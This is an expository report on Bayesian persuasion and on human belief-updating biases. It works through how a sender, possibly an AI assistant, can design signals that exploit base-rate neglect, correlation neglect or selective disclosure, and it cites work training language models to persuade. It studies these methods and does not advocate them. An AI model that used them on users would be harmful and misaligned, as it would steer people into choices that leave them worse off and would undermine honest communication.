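# Strategic persuasion of people whose belief updating is biased, and what it means for AI systems that shape beliefs

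## How a sender can influence a receiver who reasons correctly

Strategic persuasion means trying to change what someone does by choosing the information she sees. Economists and computer scientists study it with a simple model of two parties. The sender, who might be a seller, a prosecutor, a platform or an AI assistant, controls the information. The receiver sees it, forms a belief and acts. She is uncertain about some fact, called the state, such as whether a product suits her or whether an order is fraudulent. The sender cares about her action but may not care whether she gets the fact right.

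People often update their beliefs badly, and a sender who knows what mistakes they make can take them into account. The standard theory starts with a receiver who makes no mistakes. A sender can influence even her, and we identify other people's mistakes by comparing their behaviour with hers.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

The receiver starts with a prior, the probability she gives to a claim before she sees anything. A signal is one message, and its likelihood ratio is how many times more probable that message is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule then takes one line:

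posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The result, turned back into a probability, is the Bayesian posterior.

Suppose a running shoe suits one shopper in five, so the prior is 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4. An online shop shows a "recommended for you" badge to 60% of the shoppers the shoe suits and to 20% of the others, so the badge has a likelihood ratio of 3. A shopper who sees it should move to odds of 3 to 4, a probability of about 43%. A missing badge is also a signal, with a likelihood ratio of 40% over 80%, or one half. A shopper who sees no badge should move to odds of 1 to 8, about 11%.

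The ratio of 3 comes from the shop's signalling scheme, the rule that sets how likely each message is in each state, not from the badge's wording. If the shop showed the same badge with 60% probability regardless of the state, the ratio would be 1 and she would learn nothing from the badge.

### The prosecutor and the judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) showed that a sender can often gain by choosing the scheme, even when the receiver knows the scheme, knows why the sender chose it, and updates perfectly. In the paper's leading example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the right verdict and considers both kinds of mistake equally bad, so she convicts if she believes the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. (At exactly 0.5 she is indifferent, and the model assumes she convicts.) Both start with a prior probability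 of guilt of 0.3.

The prosecutor designs the investigation by choosing whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask the expert witness. The law requires him to report the outcome in full. His best design returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of the innocent ones, and "innocent" for the other 4/7.

Of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. The prosecutor's investigation returns "guilty" for all 30 of them and for 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The likelihood ratio of a "guilty" result is therefore 7/3, which turns the judge's prior odds of 3 to 7 into even odds. At those odds she convicts, so all 60 defendants with a "guilty" result are convicted. She does this knowing that 70% of defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to maximise convictions.

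| Investigation | Convictions per 100 | Innocent people convicted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Reveals everything | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| Prosecutor's best design | 60 | 30 | 70 |

As the last column shows, the judge is right 70 times in 100 under the prosecutor's design, the same as if she acquitted everyone. The prosecutor therefore gets all the benefit of the information. However, he does not make her worse off on average. No sender can do that to a Bayesian who knows the scheme, because she can always ignore the message.

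This design maximizes convictions. A guilty defendant never gets the result "innocent", since that would lose a conviction. The prosecutor also arranges for as many innocent people to get the result "guilty" as possible while the judge is still willing to convict. With one more, only 30 of the 61 people with that result would be guilty, so the judge's belief in guilt would drop to 49% and she would acquit them all.

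### Why beliefs must average to the prior

The judge ends with a belief of 0 in 40% of cases and 0.5 in the other 60%, so her average belief is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, which is her prior. The same is true of the shoe shopper. 28% of shoppers see the badge and 72% do not, and the average of their two posteriors, weighted by those shares, is the prior of 0.2. The average posterior must equal the prior because a rational person who expected the evidence to raise her belief on average would already have raised it.

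Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that this is the only constraint for a Bayesian receiver, so a sender can produce any set of posteriors that averages to the prior by choosing the right signalling scheme. The probability of sending a message in a given state is the posterior belief in that state after the message, times the message's overall frequency, divided by the state's prior probability. For the message "guilty" when the defendant is innocent, this gives 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7 = 3/7, as before.

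The constraint also explains why the prosecutor cannot get more than 60% of defendants convicted. If the judge convicts a share q of defendants, each at a belief of 0.5 or more, those cases contribute at least 0.5q to the average belief, which must equal the prior of 0.3. So q cannot exceed 0.6. Whenever the receiver has two actions and the sender always wants the same one, the maximum share of cases in which she takes it is the prior divided by the belief at which she switches. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (Pan, Tambe and colleagues, 2026) considers senders such as an online marketplace that warns merchants about fraud, and illustrates its model with a prior of 0.25 and a threshold of 0.6. With those values, a receiver who updated correctly would take the sender's preferred action at most 42% of the time.

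Harder problems can be solved with a method called concavification, which starts from a graph of the sender's payoff against the receiver's belief. If a scheme splits the prior into two posteriors, its expected payoff is the height, at the prior, of the straight line joining the graph's points at those posteriors. The highest expected payoff any scheme can achieve is therefore the height, at the prior, of the lowest concave curve that lies on or above the graph, which has roughly the shape of a string pulled tight over it. The prosecutor's payoff is 0 below a belief of 0.5 and 1 from there on, so the curve rises in a straight line from 0 at a belief of 0 to 1 at a belief of 0.5, then stays flat. Its height is twice the prior for priors up to 0.5, which gives 0.6 at a prior of 0.3.

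The sender gains wherever a string stretched over the graph of his expected payoff against the receiver's belief would lie above the graph. If the graph is concave, the sender does best by revealing nothing; if it is convex, he does best by revealing everything. The prosecutor gains because his payoff jumps when the judge's belief in guilt reaches 0.5, the point at which she convicts. A result that lowers her belief from 0.3 to 0 does not hurt him, because she was going to acquit anyway, while one that raises it to 0.5 wins a conviction. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that the gain can become arbitrarily small when the receiver has very many actions to choose from.

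### Commitment, and policies that users cannot see

The judge needed the figure 3/7 for her calculation. The model assumes that she has it and can rely on it, which is called the commitment assumption. *Information Bargaining* (2025) splits this assumption into three parts: the sender settles the scheme before the game begins, tells the receiver honestly what it is, and then draws the messages as promised. Kamenica and Gentzkow point to settings where the assumption roughly holds. American law requires prosecutors to hand over evidence that favours the accused, and drug companies must submit the design of a trial before they run it.

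Training fixes an AI model's policy in advance, and the model then draws its messages from that policy. Cheng and You (2025) rely on this in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, where the sender is a language model and the signalling scheme is its distribution over possible texts, given the facts and the goal. They trained the sender with rewards for moving a second language model towards a chosen position. Even a small model with three billion parameters became much more persuasive.

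Users of such a system lack an honest description of how it selects what they see. A user sees one answer or one ranked list and does not know how often she would have seen the same thing if the facts had been different.

How much this matters depends on what the judge assumes. Suppose she believes that the investigation flags every guilty defendant and only 1/7 of the innocent, when it actually returns "guilty" for everyone. She computes a likelihood ratio of 7, arrives at a belief of 0.75 and convicts all 100 defendants. She applies Bayes' rule correctly, but to a scheme that differs from the real one. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that no other form of communication gives the sender a better outcome than commitment does, but the proof assumes that the receiver understands the sender's strategy. To get convictions in more than 60% of cases, the prosecutor needs a judge who misunderstands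 the scheme or updates incorrectly.

Users can partly learn a hidden scheme from experience. *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion* (Probine, Karabag and Topcu, 2025) studies a receiver who keeps count of which messages went with which outcomes. It shows that the sender's loss, compared with a known scheme, is at most a quantity that shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds and grows as the receiver's posterior nears the point where she would switch actions. The prosecutor's scheme puts the judge's posterior exactly at that point, so a judge working from past cases would often estimate a probability of guilt slightly below 0.5 and acquit. A sender facing such learners does better to move the posterior further past the switching point, which requires revealing more information. However, the receiver in this model finds out the truth after every round, while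 a shopper rarely learns whether a shoe she didn't buy would have fitted.

An audit could substitute for experience. *Certified Learning and Equilibrium Implementation under Opaque Partial Commitment* (Zhang and Li, 2026) models a platform that follows a binding policy with some probability and otherwise recommends whatever serves it best, and users cannot tell which has happened. If the prosecutor is bound by his policy with probability 0.8 and otherwise always reports "guilty", innocent defendants get that report with probability 0.8 × 3/7 + 0.2, or about 0.54. The judge's belief that a defendant reported as guilty is in fact guilty then falls to 0.44, so she convicts nobody. The prosecutor can fix this by changing the binding policy to report only 2/7 of innocent defendants as guilty. This brings the overall share of innocent defendants reported as guilty back to 3/7 and the conviction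 rate back to 60%.

The judge needs to know only the blend. Zhang and Li show that users can learn it from a certified sample of past recommendations and their outcomes, even when they cannot separate policy from discretion in that sample. But the platform must not influence the sample, and its later behaviour must come from the same underlying policy. Few platforms have accepted such an arrangement, so I would treat the result more as a specification for an auditor than as a description of current practice.

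A sender that cannot commit may still persuade as often as one that can, provided it cannot forge evidence. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025) considers a seller who privately runs as many tests as circumstances allow and chooses which results to show the buyer. The prior probability that the product is good is 0.5, and the buyer will buy only if her belief reaches 0.75. A seller who could commit would use a test that passes every good product and one bad product in three, and would sell two times in three. Suppose the seller cannot commit but can run two tests on average. In the equilibrium the paper constructs (a pattern of play in which neither side can gain by changing its own behavior), the seller uses a stricter test, which passes every good product and one bad product in five. It repeats the test as often as it can and shows a single pass if it has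 one. Repetition raises a bad product's chance of showing a pass to one in three. The buyer accounts for this, so a pass brings her belief to 0.75, and the seller still sells two times in three.

That is the seller's best equilibrium, and there may be worse ones. According to *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026), a sender gets the commitment payoff in every equilibrium unless both that payoff exceeds the payoff from full disclosure and the receiver is unsure how many more experiments the sender could run. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2022) found that laboratory subjects responded to commitment in the predicted direction, but some senders seemed not to respond to it and revealed too much when their information was verifiable and too little when it was not.

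### Persuasion, deception and exploitation

Whether the prosecutor has deceived anyone depends on the definition. In *Lying and Deception in Games*, Sobel (2019) calls a message persuasive if it leads the receiver to an action she would not have taken on her prior alone. He defines a lie as a statement the sender believes to be false, and calls a message deceptive if it leaves the receiver further from the truth than another message the sender could have sent. Suppose a sender, such as an AI assistant, knows the facts and follows the prosecutor's scheme. When it sends "guilty" about an innocent person, it deceives the judge in Sobel's sense, because "innocent" would have led her straight to the truth. It can do this without lying, and her beliefs are still correct on average. Cheng and You describe the same kind of partial disclosure as influence without deception, so they differ from Sobel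 only in what they call it.

In this report, exploitation requires an updating error, meaning a systematic gap between the receiver's belief and the Bayesian posterior. A sender exploits a receiver when it uses that error to get her to take an action that leaves her worse off and that she would not take if she updated correctly on the same messages. The judge makes no such error, so the prosecutor does not exploit her, even though 30 innocent people are in prison.

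Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, define manipulation as any deliberate attempt to get around a person's capacity to reason, whether through her biases or through misrepresentation. They hold that the attempt wrongs her even when it fails. Exploitation, by contrast, requires the attempt to succeed and leave her worse off. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. A test based on updating errors will not settle that dispute, but it can be calculated.

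A receiver who reasons incorrectly can be harder or easier to persuade than one who reasons correctly. de Clippel and Zhang (2020), in *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, give two extreme cases. The worst receiver for a sender is a stubborn one who never changes her mind, and the best is a gullible one who adopts any belief put to her. Most people fall somewhere between. Some give too much weight to what they already believed, and others give it too little, like a judge who forgets how rare guilt is. For all of them, the averaging constraint can fail, and so can the 60% ceiling that depends on it. This raises the question of what changes for the sender and the receiver when the sender knows how the receiver's updating is wrong.

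## The systematic errors people make when they update beliefs

Psychologists have measured updating errors since the 1960s with a simple task. An experimenter fills two urns with coloured chips in known proportions, picks one urn at random, draws some chips from it and asks a participant how likely it is that they came from a particular urn. The participant knows the prior and could work out the likelihood ratio, so the experimenter can compare the participant's answer with the Bayesian posterior.

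The psychologist Ward Edwards gave a well-known example of people updating too little in 1968. One urn contains 70% red chips and 30% blue, and the other contains the reverse. Twelve draws from one of the urns give eight red chips and four blue. Each red chip multiplies the odds that it is the mostly red urn by 7/3, and each blue chip cancels a red one, so the four surplus red chips multiply the odds by about 30. The probability of the mostly red urn should rise from 50% to 97%, but most people say 70% or 80%.

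### Conservatism and base-rate neglect

Conservatism means moving too little. A common formula makes the held belief a weighted average:

held belief = χ × prior + (1 − χ) × Bayesian posterior

Answers of 70% and 80% to Edwards's problem correspond to χ values of 0.57 and 0.36, respectively. Tang and Ho (2021) use a general version of this formula in *On the Bayesian Rational Assumption in Information Design*. In their persuasion experiment with 400 online workers, a model with distorted beliefs and random variation in choices explained behaviour better than the Bayesian model did. The random variation may account for part of the improvement, so the result does not show how much comes from distorted beliefs.

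The weighted average also cannot show whether someone gave too little weight to the evidence or too much to the prior. A rule named after the economist David Grether separates the two:

posterior odds = (prior odds)^α × (likelihood ratio)^β

Under Bayes' rule, both exponents are 1. A β below 1 means underinference (reading a signal as weaker than it is), and a β above 1 means overinference. An α below 1 means base-rate neglect (giving the prior too little weight). Edwards's problem starts from even odds, so α makes no difference, and the usual answers imply a β between 0.25 and 0.41.

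*Base-Rate Neglect* (Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin, 2019) revisits the experiment that made the second error famous. In 1973 Kahneman and Tversky gave people short descriptions of men and asked how likely each man was to be an engineer rather than a lawyer. They told one group that 70% of the men were engineers and another group that 30% were. For any description, the odds that the man is an engineer should be 5.4 times as high in the first group as in the second. The average answers were 55% and 50%, so the odds were only 1.2 times as high, which implies an α of about 0.12.

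Most estimates are less extreme. The table pools urn experiments from sixteen papers in which participants saw all the signals at once, and from eight in which the signals came one at a time.

| Experiments | β (weight on evidence) | α (weight on prior) |
|---|---|---|
| Signals shown together | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Signals shown together, accuracy rewarded | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Signals shown one at a time | 0.53 | 0.88 |

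People therefore tend to underweight both the evidence and the prior. If the shopper from the running-shoe example, whose prior is 20%, has the exponents in the last row, the badge moves her to 35% instead of 43%, and a missing badge moves her to 17% instead of 11%. Her updated beliefs average 22% instead of 20%, so the averaging constraint fails.

Base-rate neglect can make weak supporting evidence lower a belief. Someone with an α of 0.6 who is 80% sure of a claim and sees evidence for it with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 ends up 73% sure.

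### Strong and weak signals

These averages hide how the error varies with signal strength, and older experiments rarely used weak signals. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) showed 500 people signals of 16 different strengths, starting from even odds. People overinferred from signals that were right less than about 64% of the time and underinferred from more accurate ones. If S is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, people acted on average as if this logarithm were 0.88 × S^0.76. The next table shows what this formula implies.

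| Accuracy of the signal | Bayesian posterior | Predicted belief | Implied β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 51.9% | 1.9 |
| 55% | 55% | 56.5% | 1.3 |
| 75% | 75% | 72% | 0.86 |
| 90% | 90% | 83% | 0.73 |
| 99% | 99% | 94% | 0.61 |

People overreact to any one weak signal by only a small absolute amount, but this matters because they meet so many weak signals. Augenblick and colleagues looked for the same pattern in more than 5 million sports bets and 4 million daily prices of stock-index options. Even with real stakes and experienced traders, prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and news was not very informative, and too little when the outcome was close.

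People also respond too little to the number of signals. Kahneman and Tversky described two decks of cards, one with two-thirds of its cards marked "a" and the other with one-third, and asked which deck a sample came from. The correct probability of the first deck is 80% after four a's and two b's, 94% after eight and four, and over 99.99% after forty and twenty. The median answers were 68%, 70% and 70%. People seemed to judge by the proportion of a's and ignore the sample size. Later experiments found that people do take sample size into account, but less than they should.

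### Confirmation bias and motivated updating

Confirmation bias covers several habits, including looking for agreeable evidence and remembering it better. As an updating error, it means β is higher for signals that support what a person already believes than for signals that contradict it. Suppose β is 1 for supporting evidence and 0.5 for contrary evidence. Two people, one 75% sure of a claim and the other 25% sure, read the same two studies, one with a likelihood ratio of 4 and the other with 1/4. The studies cancel out, so neither person's belief should change. Instead, the first becomes 86% sure and the second 14% sure.

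In 1979, Lord, Ross and Lepper gave 24 supporters and 24 opponents of capital punishment the same two studies, one finding that it deters crime and one finding that it does not. Both groups said their views had become more extreme, in opposite directions. Later work has not always found this effect. It tends to appear when researchers ask people how much their views changed, but not when they measure the views before and after.

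Motivated updating has the same form, with a higher β for welcome news than for unwelcome news. Möbius, Niederle, Niehaus and Rosenblat gave people noisy feedback on their IQ quiz scores and found that they updated too little on both good and bad news, but more on good news. Coutts compared such feedback with information that was neither good nor bad for the participants and found no difference in how they updated, which suggests that wishful thinking did not affect their updating. Jakobsen (2025), in *Coarse Bayesian Updating*, calls the evidence on good and bad news mixed. A sender could rely on motivated updating less than on any other error in this section.

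### Repeated and selected messages

Correlation neglect means treating messages that share a source as independent evidence. If a shopper sees the same shoe badge on three pages, the second and third sightings add no evidence, so her belief should stay at the 43% she reached after the first. If she counts each sighting as new evidence, she multiplies her original odds by 3 × 3 × 3 and reaches 87%.

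In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019), Enke and Zimmermann tested whether people account for overlap between their sources. Participants estimated an unknown quantity from four equally reliable signals. They saw the first signal directly, and three intermediaries each reported the average of the first signal and a different one of the other three. A participant could recover all four signals with simple arithmetic and give each a weight of 25%. Averaging the four messages instead gives the first signal a weight of 62.5%. Many participants roughly averaged the messages, though others got it right, and drawing attention to the underlying signals reduced the error considerably. Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin have proved that a sender with enough coordinated messages can almost completely manipulate a receiver who treats those messages as independent.

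Selection neglect means treating the items one sees as a fair sample of those that exist. Suppose that a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and that 70% of reviews are favourable if it is good and 40% if it is bad. A shop has ten reviews and shows a buyer three, all favourable. If the shop picked them at random, the likelihood ratio is 1.75³, or 5.4, and the buyer should be 84% sure that the product is good. If the shop picked them because they were favourable, the buyer learns only that at least three of the ten reviews are favourable. This is almost certain for a good product and 83% likely for a bad one, so the buyer should be only 55% sure.

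In Enke's experiment, *What You See Is All There Is* (2020), participants estimated an average but saw only the numbers that fitted an earlier signal. A substantial share simply averaged the numbers they saw. Many of these people did not think of the missing numbers at all.

With a fixed prior, conservatism and Grether's rule are distortion functions, meaning they turn each Bayesian posterior into one particular wrong belief. Correlation neglect and selection neglect are not distortion functions, because the belief they produce depends on how the sender packaged the evidence. Two packages that should lead to the same posterior can therefore lead to different beliefs.

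### Irrelevant details and coarse beliefs

A signal that is equally likely in both states should not change anyone's beliefs. *Fooling Yourself* (Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it does in a preregistered experiment. In one version, participants investigated a series of thefts with two suspects. Some clues pointed to one suspect, and others described the investigation but gave no evidence about who was guilty. A second version replaced the uninformative clues with messages saying that there was no new information. A third used balls drawn from urns, with white balls as the uninformative signal. Participants knew the probabilities throughout.

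| Form of the uninformative signal | Average change in belief | Participants classed as resetting |
|---|---|---|
| Clue in a story | 14 points | 37% |
| White ball from an urn | 10 points | 22% |
| "No new information" message in the same story | 5 points | 9% |

The participants in the last column tended to go back to exactly 50%, whatever they had believed before. In terms of Grether's rule, α briefly drops to 0, so earlier evidence no longer affects the belief. The same story with honest "no information" messages produced few resets, so the story itself did not cause them. Earlier urn studies disagreed about whether neutral evidence moves people at all. Even in the story version, the largest group of participants, 47%, followed a rule that ignores empty clues.

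In Jakobsen's coarse Bayesian model, a person divides the possible beliefs into ranges, each with one representative belief. After a signal, she adopts the representative of the range that contains the Bayesian posterior. Suppose the shoe shopper's representative beliefs are 20% for the range below 40%, 55% for 40% to 70%, and 90% above that, and she starts at 20%. A badge with a likelihood ratio of 2 should move her to 33%, but she stays at 20%. A badge with a ratio of 3 should move her to 43%, but she jumps to 55%. She underreacts to the first badge and overreacts to the second, and a small change in the evidence can have a large effect or none.

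Jakobsen proves that the larger the distortion in a person's updating, the more she can lose in the worst case compared with a Bayesian. But a more biased person is not worse off in every decision, because many distortions never change what she does.

### Advice from algorithms

In experiments on advice, people usually make an estimate, see a recommendation and then have a chance to revise. The weight on advice is the fraction of the distance from their first estimate to the recommendation that they move. Someone who first says 160, sees a recommendation of 200 and settles on 180 has given the advice a weight of one half. That weight is right if she and the adviser are equally accurate and make independent errors, but too low if the adviser is much more accurate.

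Logg, Minson and Moore, in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), gave people identical advice and varied only whether they attributed it to an algorithm or to other people. Participants gave the advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm. Professional forecasters gave algorithmic advice less weight than laypeople did, which hurt their accuracy.

*Algorithm Aversion* (2015) found the opposite. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let some participants watch a statistical model make forecasts before choosing whether to bet on the model or on a human. Those who had seen the model make mistakes were less willing to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the human. The two findings are compatible, since people may start with a high opinion of an algorithm and lower it too far when they see it fail. If so, an adviser would keep its initial advantage as long as people didn't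 see its mistakes. Both papers predate conversational AI and used simple numerical advice, so they provide little evidence about an assistant that explains itself.

### Misreading a signal and misjudging its sender

A receiver may misread the strength of a test result, or she may fail to ask why the sender chose that test. Urn experiments measure only the first mistake, because they don't include a sender who has a motive for choosing the test.

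Guan's *The Errors behind Being Persuaded* and Geng and Guan's *Disentangling Probabilistic and Strategic Errors* report on an experiment Guan designed to measure both. In one version, a persuader knows whether the state is good or bad and wants the receiver to accept whichever it is. The persuader chooses between a perfect test and one that is right 75% of the time. The receiver sees the persuader's choice of test and the result, and reports her belief at each stage. The prior probability of a good state is 40%, and accepting is worthwhile for her if she believes that probability is at least 44%.

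Suppose the weaker test gives a good result, which has a likelihood ratio of 3. A receiver who considers only the result raises her belief that the state is good from 40% to 67% and accepts. But persuaders chose the weaker test 82% of the time when the state was bad and only 27% of the time when it was good. The choice alone should lower her belief to 18%, and the good result then raises it to 39%, so she should reject. In a version of the experiment that asked only for decisions, receivers accepted between 52% and 70% of the time after a good result from the weaker test, depending on the setting.

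Guan concludes that the two mistakes are similar in size and largely unrelated. "Similar" is meant loosely, since Geng and Guan count two errors as comparable if neither has more than ten times the effect of the other. By that measure, the mistakes were comparable for about 80% to 90% of receivers, though misjudging the persuader had the larger effect for most people. The correlation between the two mistakes was 0.06 to 0.19, or 0.08 to 0.28 after correcting for measurement error. The corrected figures are imprecise, so a moderate correlation remains possible. Still, someone who handles probabilities well may be naive about motives. Knapp and Stelzeneder (2026), in *The impact of misinformation on consumer choices*, make a similar distinction for fake reviews, between misjudging how credible a review is and updating badly on it.

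### How stable the errors are

A sender can use an error only if it recurs in the situation he cares about. Some differences between people look systematic. Augenblick and colleagues found that people who scored lower on a test of reflective thinking overinferred more from weak signals and underinferred more from strong ones. Practice within the experiment reduced both errors. Geng and Guan report that the total size of the errors was about the same on average in four versions of their game. Each participant played only one version, so the study can't show whether an individual's errors are stable across versions. Naivety about the persuader did vary between versions.

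The exponents also change with the task. In the eight papers where participants saw signals one at a time, β ranged from 0.25 to 1.23 and α from 0.51 to 1.88. In several experiments, a third to a half of participants did not update at all after a given signal. An average β of 0.5 may therefore come from a mix of people who ignore the signal and people who use most of it, and a scheme built for the average would suit neither group.

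Benjamin and colleagues point out that base-rate neglect makes beliefs depend on how someone divides up the possibilities, so wording can change a belief even when the evidence is uninformative. Take a manager with an α of 0.5 who thinks there is a 50% chance that one employee is at least as good as another. If she splits "worse" into "worse but competent" and "worse and incompetent", each with a prior of 25%, an uninformative report lowers her belief in "at least as good" from 50% to 41%. Without the split, the same report leaves it at 50%.

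Training does not reliably transfer to new kinds of problems. Donnell and DuCharme told participants the correct answer after each of 60 problems, and the underinference disappeared, mostly within the first ten. But on a new kind of problem that untrained people usually get right, the trained participants overinferred, because they had learned to give more extreme answers rather than to reason better.

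A sender who addresses a large population can count on the direction of several errors: people underuse large samples and strong evidence, neglect base rates, and fail to account for information they do not see. The size of an error is much less consistent from one setting to another. To exploit a particular person's error, the sender would probably have to learn it from choices much like the one he wants to influence.

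### When apparent bias is reasonable

Some of these apparent errors may arise because an observer who sees only a person's final belief has to assume her prior. Suppose a shopper thinks a shoe has a 10% chance of suiting her, and the badge correctly moves her to 25%. An analyst who assumes she started at 20% will calculate a β of 0.26 and wrongly call her conservative. Laboratory experiments avoid this problem by telling participants the prior, but a shop's data do not contain it.

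She may also doubt the source. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, model a person who applies Bayes' rule but trusts the stated signalling scheme only to a degree τ. For each state, she replaces the stated probability of a signal with

τ × stated probability + (1 − τ) × probability under the scheme she suspects

Suppose the shoe shopper gives equal weight to the shop's stated rates, 60% and 20%, and to her suspicion that 40% of all shoppers see the badge regardless. Averaging these gives probabilities of 50% and 30%, so the likelihood ratio falls from 3 to 5/3 and her belief rises from 20% to 29%. She looks conservative, with a χ of 0.59, but she has reasoned correctly from her doubts. Noor and Yang also show that limited trust can produce a form of confirmation bias. They cite an experiment by Hu in which 95% of subjects behaved as if they did not fully trust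 the information structure, so distrust may be common even in the laboratory.

Their model suggests a way to tell doubt from error. Suppose the shop makes the badge ten times rarer, so that 6% and 2% of shoppers see it. The likelihood ratio is still 3, so a person who follows Grether's rule reacts as before. But the doubtful shopper now thinks a badge is much more likely to come from the scheme she suspects, so her belief moves only to about 21.5%.

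Distrust can also explain why weak arguments backfire. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) models a listener who allows for the speaker's hidden agenda. She expects a speaker who wants to persuade her to use the strongest argument available, so a weak one suggests that nothing better exists. Base-rate neglect also predicts that weak support can lower a belief, but it predicts this even when the speaker has no stake in the outcome.

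*The adaptive nature of confirmation bias* (Brody, Friston and colleagues, 2026) shows that someone choosing between sources, such as newspapers, can minimise her expected error by picking one that leans towards her current view. The proof uses mathematics from quantum theory and allows for sources whose reports have no joint probability distribution. The result supports confirmation bias as a strategy for choosing which evidence to look for, but does not justify misreading evidence once it arrives.

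The distinction between doubt and error matters to the sender as well as the receiver. If he mistakes a doubtful shopper for a conservative one, he may try to shift her beliefs with a rarer and more striking message. Such a message would shift a conservative shopper's beliefs further, but a doubtful shopper may find it suspicious and discount it more.

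## Choosing one message for a receiver whose error is known

Suppose the prosecutor knows exactly how the judge misreads evidence, and the judge knows how he designed the investigation. He sends her one message, the result, and she acts on the belief she forms from it. De Clippel and Zhang showed that for many updating errors, he only has to redraw one graph and can then find his best investigation by the same method he would use on a judge who makes no mistakes.

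### The distorted payoff curve

For a conservative judge with χ = 0.3 and a prior of 0.3, the distortion function is

held belief = 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × Bayesian posterior

A result that should make her 50% sure of guilt therefore leaves her 44% sure. For Grether's rule the function is easier to write in odds:

held odds = (prior odds)^(α − β) × (Bayesian posterior odds)^β

This is the same rule as before, with the likelihood ratio rewritten as the Bayesian posterior odds divided by the prior odds.

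The function lets the prosecutor separate what he controls from the judge's error. The Bayesian posteriors must still average to the prior, because they are the actual probabilities of guilt given each result, however the judge interprets it. Each Bayesian posterior leads to one held belief, which leads to one verdict and one payoff for the prosecutor. So he plots his payoff against the Bayesian posterior instead of the judge's belief, and stretches the string over that graph as before.

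If the sender cares about the state as well as the receiver's action, he uses her distorted belief to predict what she will do and the correct belief to calculate his expected payoff.

A sender gains from persuasion only if his best scheme does better than silence. For a Bayesian, an empty message has the same effect as silence, but it can change a biased receiver's belief. A judge with α = 0.5 and β = 1 who starts at 30% moves to 39.6% after a report that contains no evidence. If her threshold for conviction were 35%, she would acquit everyone when the prosecutor stayed silent and convict everyone after an empty report.

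### Which errors have a distortion function

The exact test is whether, for any given prior, the receiver's belief after a message depends only on the relative probabilities of that message in the different states. Relabeling the message, changing the other messages she might have seen, or multiplying the message's probability in every state by the same number must not change her belief.

The method covers conservatism and Grether's rule. It also covers rules that pull beliefs towards a fixed point other than the prior, such as 50%, and motivated updating, in which a person balances accuracy against closeness to a belief she prefers. It even covers some people who apply Bayes' rule correctly, such as a receiver whose prior differs from the sender's, or one who gives small probabilities too much weight when she decides.

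The shoe shopper who only half trusts the shop fails the test, because a rarer badge with the same likelihood ratio moves her less. A reader who stops paying attention when a report has too many possible outcomes also fails. A person with confirmation bias who sometimes mistakes a contrary signal for a supporting one fails too, because the same signal can leave her with either of two beliefs.

Correlation neglect also fails. In an example from de Clippel and Zhang, two tests both come back positive. This pair of results is equally likely in both states, so the correct belief is 50%. Someone who treats the tests as independent ends up with a belief between 69% and 80%, depending on how common the pair is.

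### The prosecutor and five judges

The prior probability of guilt is again 0.3, and the judge convicts at a held belief of 0.5. The conservative judge's held belief is 0.09 + 0.7 × (Bayesian posterior), so she convicts only if the Bayesian posterior after a "guilty" result is at least 0.41 / 0.7, or 0.586. The prosecutor's payoff curve still jumps from 0 to 1, but at 0.586 instead of 0.5. His best investigation again returns "guilty" for all 30 guilty defendants in 100, and adds 21.2 innocent ones, which lowers the share of guilty people to 58.6%. The conviction rate is 0.3 / 0.586, or 51.2%.

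Pan and colleagues give the general formula for the Bayesian posterior that a conservative receiver requires. In terms of χ, it is

prior + (threshold − prior) / (1 − χ)

In the fraud-warning example, the prior is 0.25 and the threshold is 0.6. A χ of 0.3 raises the required posterior to 0.75, so the merchant takes the marketplace's preferred action 33% of the time, compared with 42% for a merchant who updates correctly.

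Persuasion becomes impossible when the formula requires a posterior above 1. For the judge, this happens once χ exceeds 0.5 / 0.7, or about 0.71. At χ = 0.75, even conclusive proof of guilt would leave her only 47.5% sure.

A judge with base-rate neglect (α = 0.5, β = 1) is much easier to convince. She treats prior odds of 3 to 7 as the square root of 3/7, or 0.65, so a likelihood ratio of 1.53 brings her to even odds. The prosecutor can therefore return "guilty" for 65% of innocent defendants. She convicts 75.8 people in 100, believing that half of them are guilty, when the true share is 39.6%. If she interpreted the same result correctly, she would acquit them all. The prosecutor is exploiting her error, and this causes many more wrong verdicts.

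| Judge | Likelihood ratio she needs | Truly guilty among the convicted | Convictions per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 2.33 | 50% | 60 |
| Conservative (χ = 0.3) | 3.30 | 58.6% | 51.2 |
| Base-rate neglect (α = 0.5, β = 1) | 1.53 | 39.6% | 75.8 |
| Overinference (α = 1, β = 2) | 1.53 | 39.6% | 75.8 |
| Underinference (α = 1, β = 0.5) | 5.44 | 70% | 42.9 |

The rows for base-rate neglect and overinference match because the threshold is one half. At that threshold, the likelihood ratio a judge needs is 7/3 raised to the power α/β, so only the ratio of the weight on the prior (α) to the weight on the evidence (β) matters. Halving the weight on the prior therefore has the same effect for the prosecutor as doubling the weight on the evidence.

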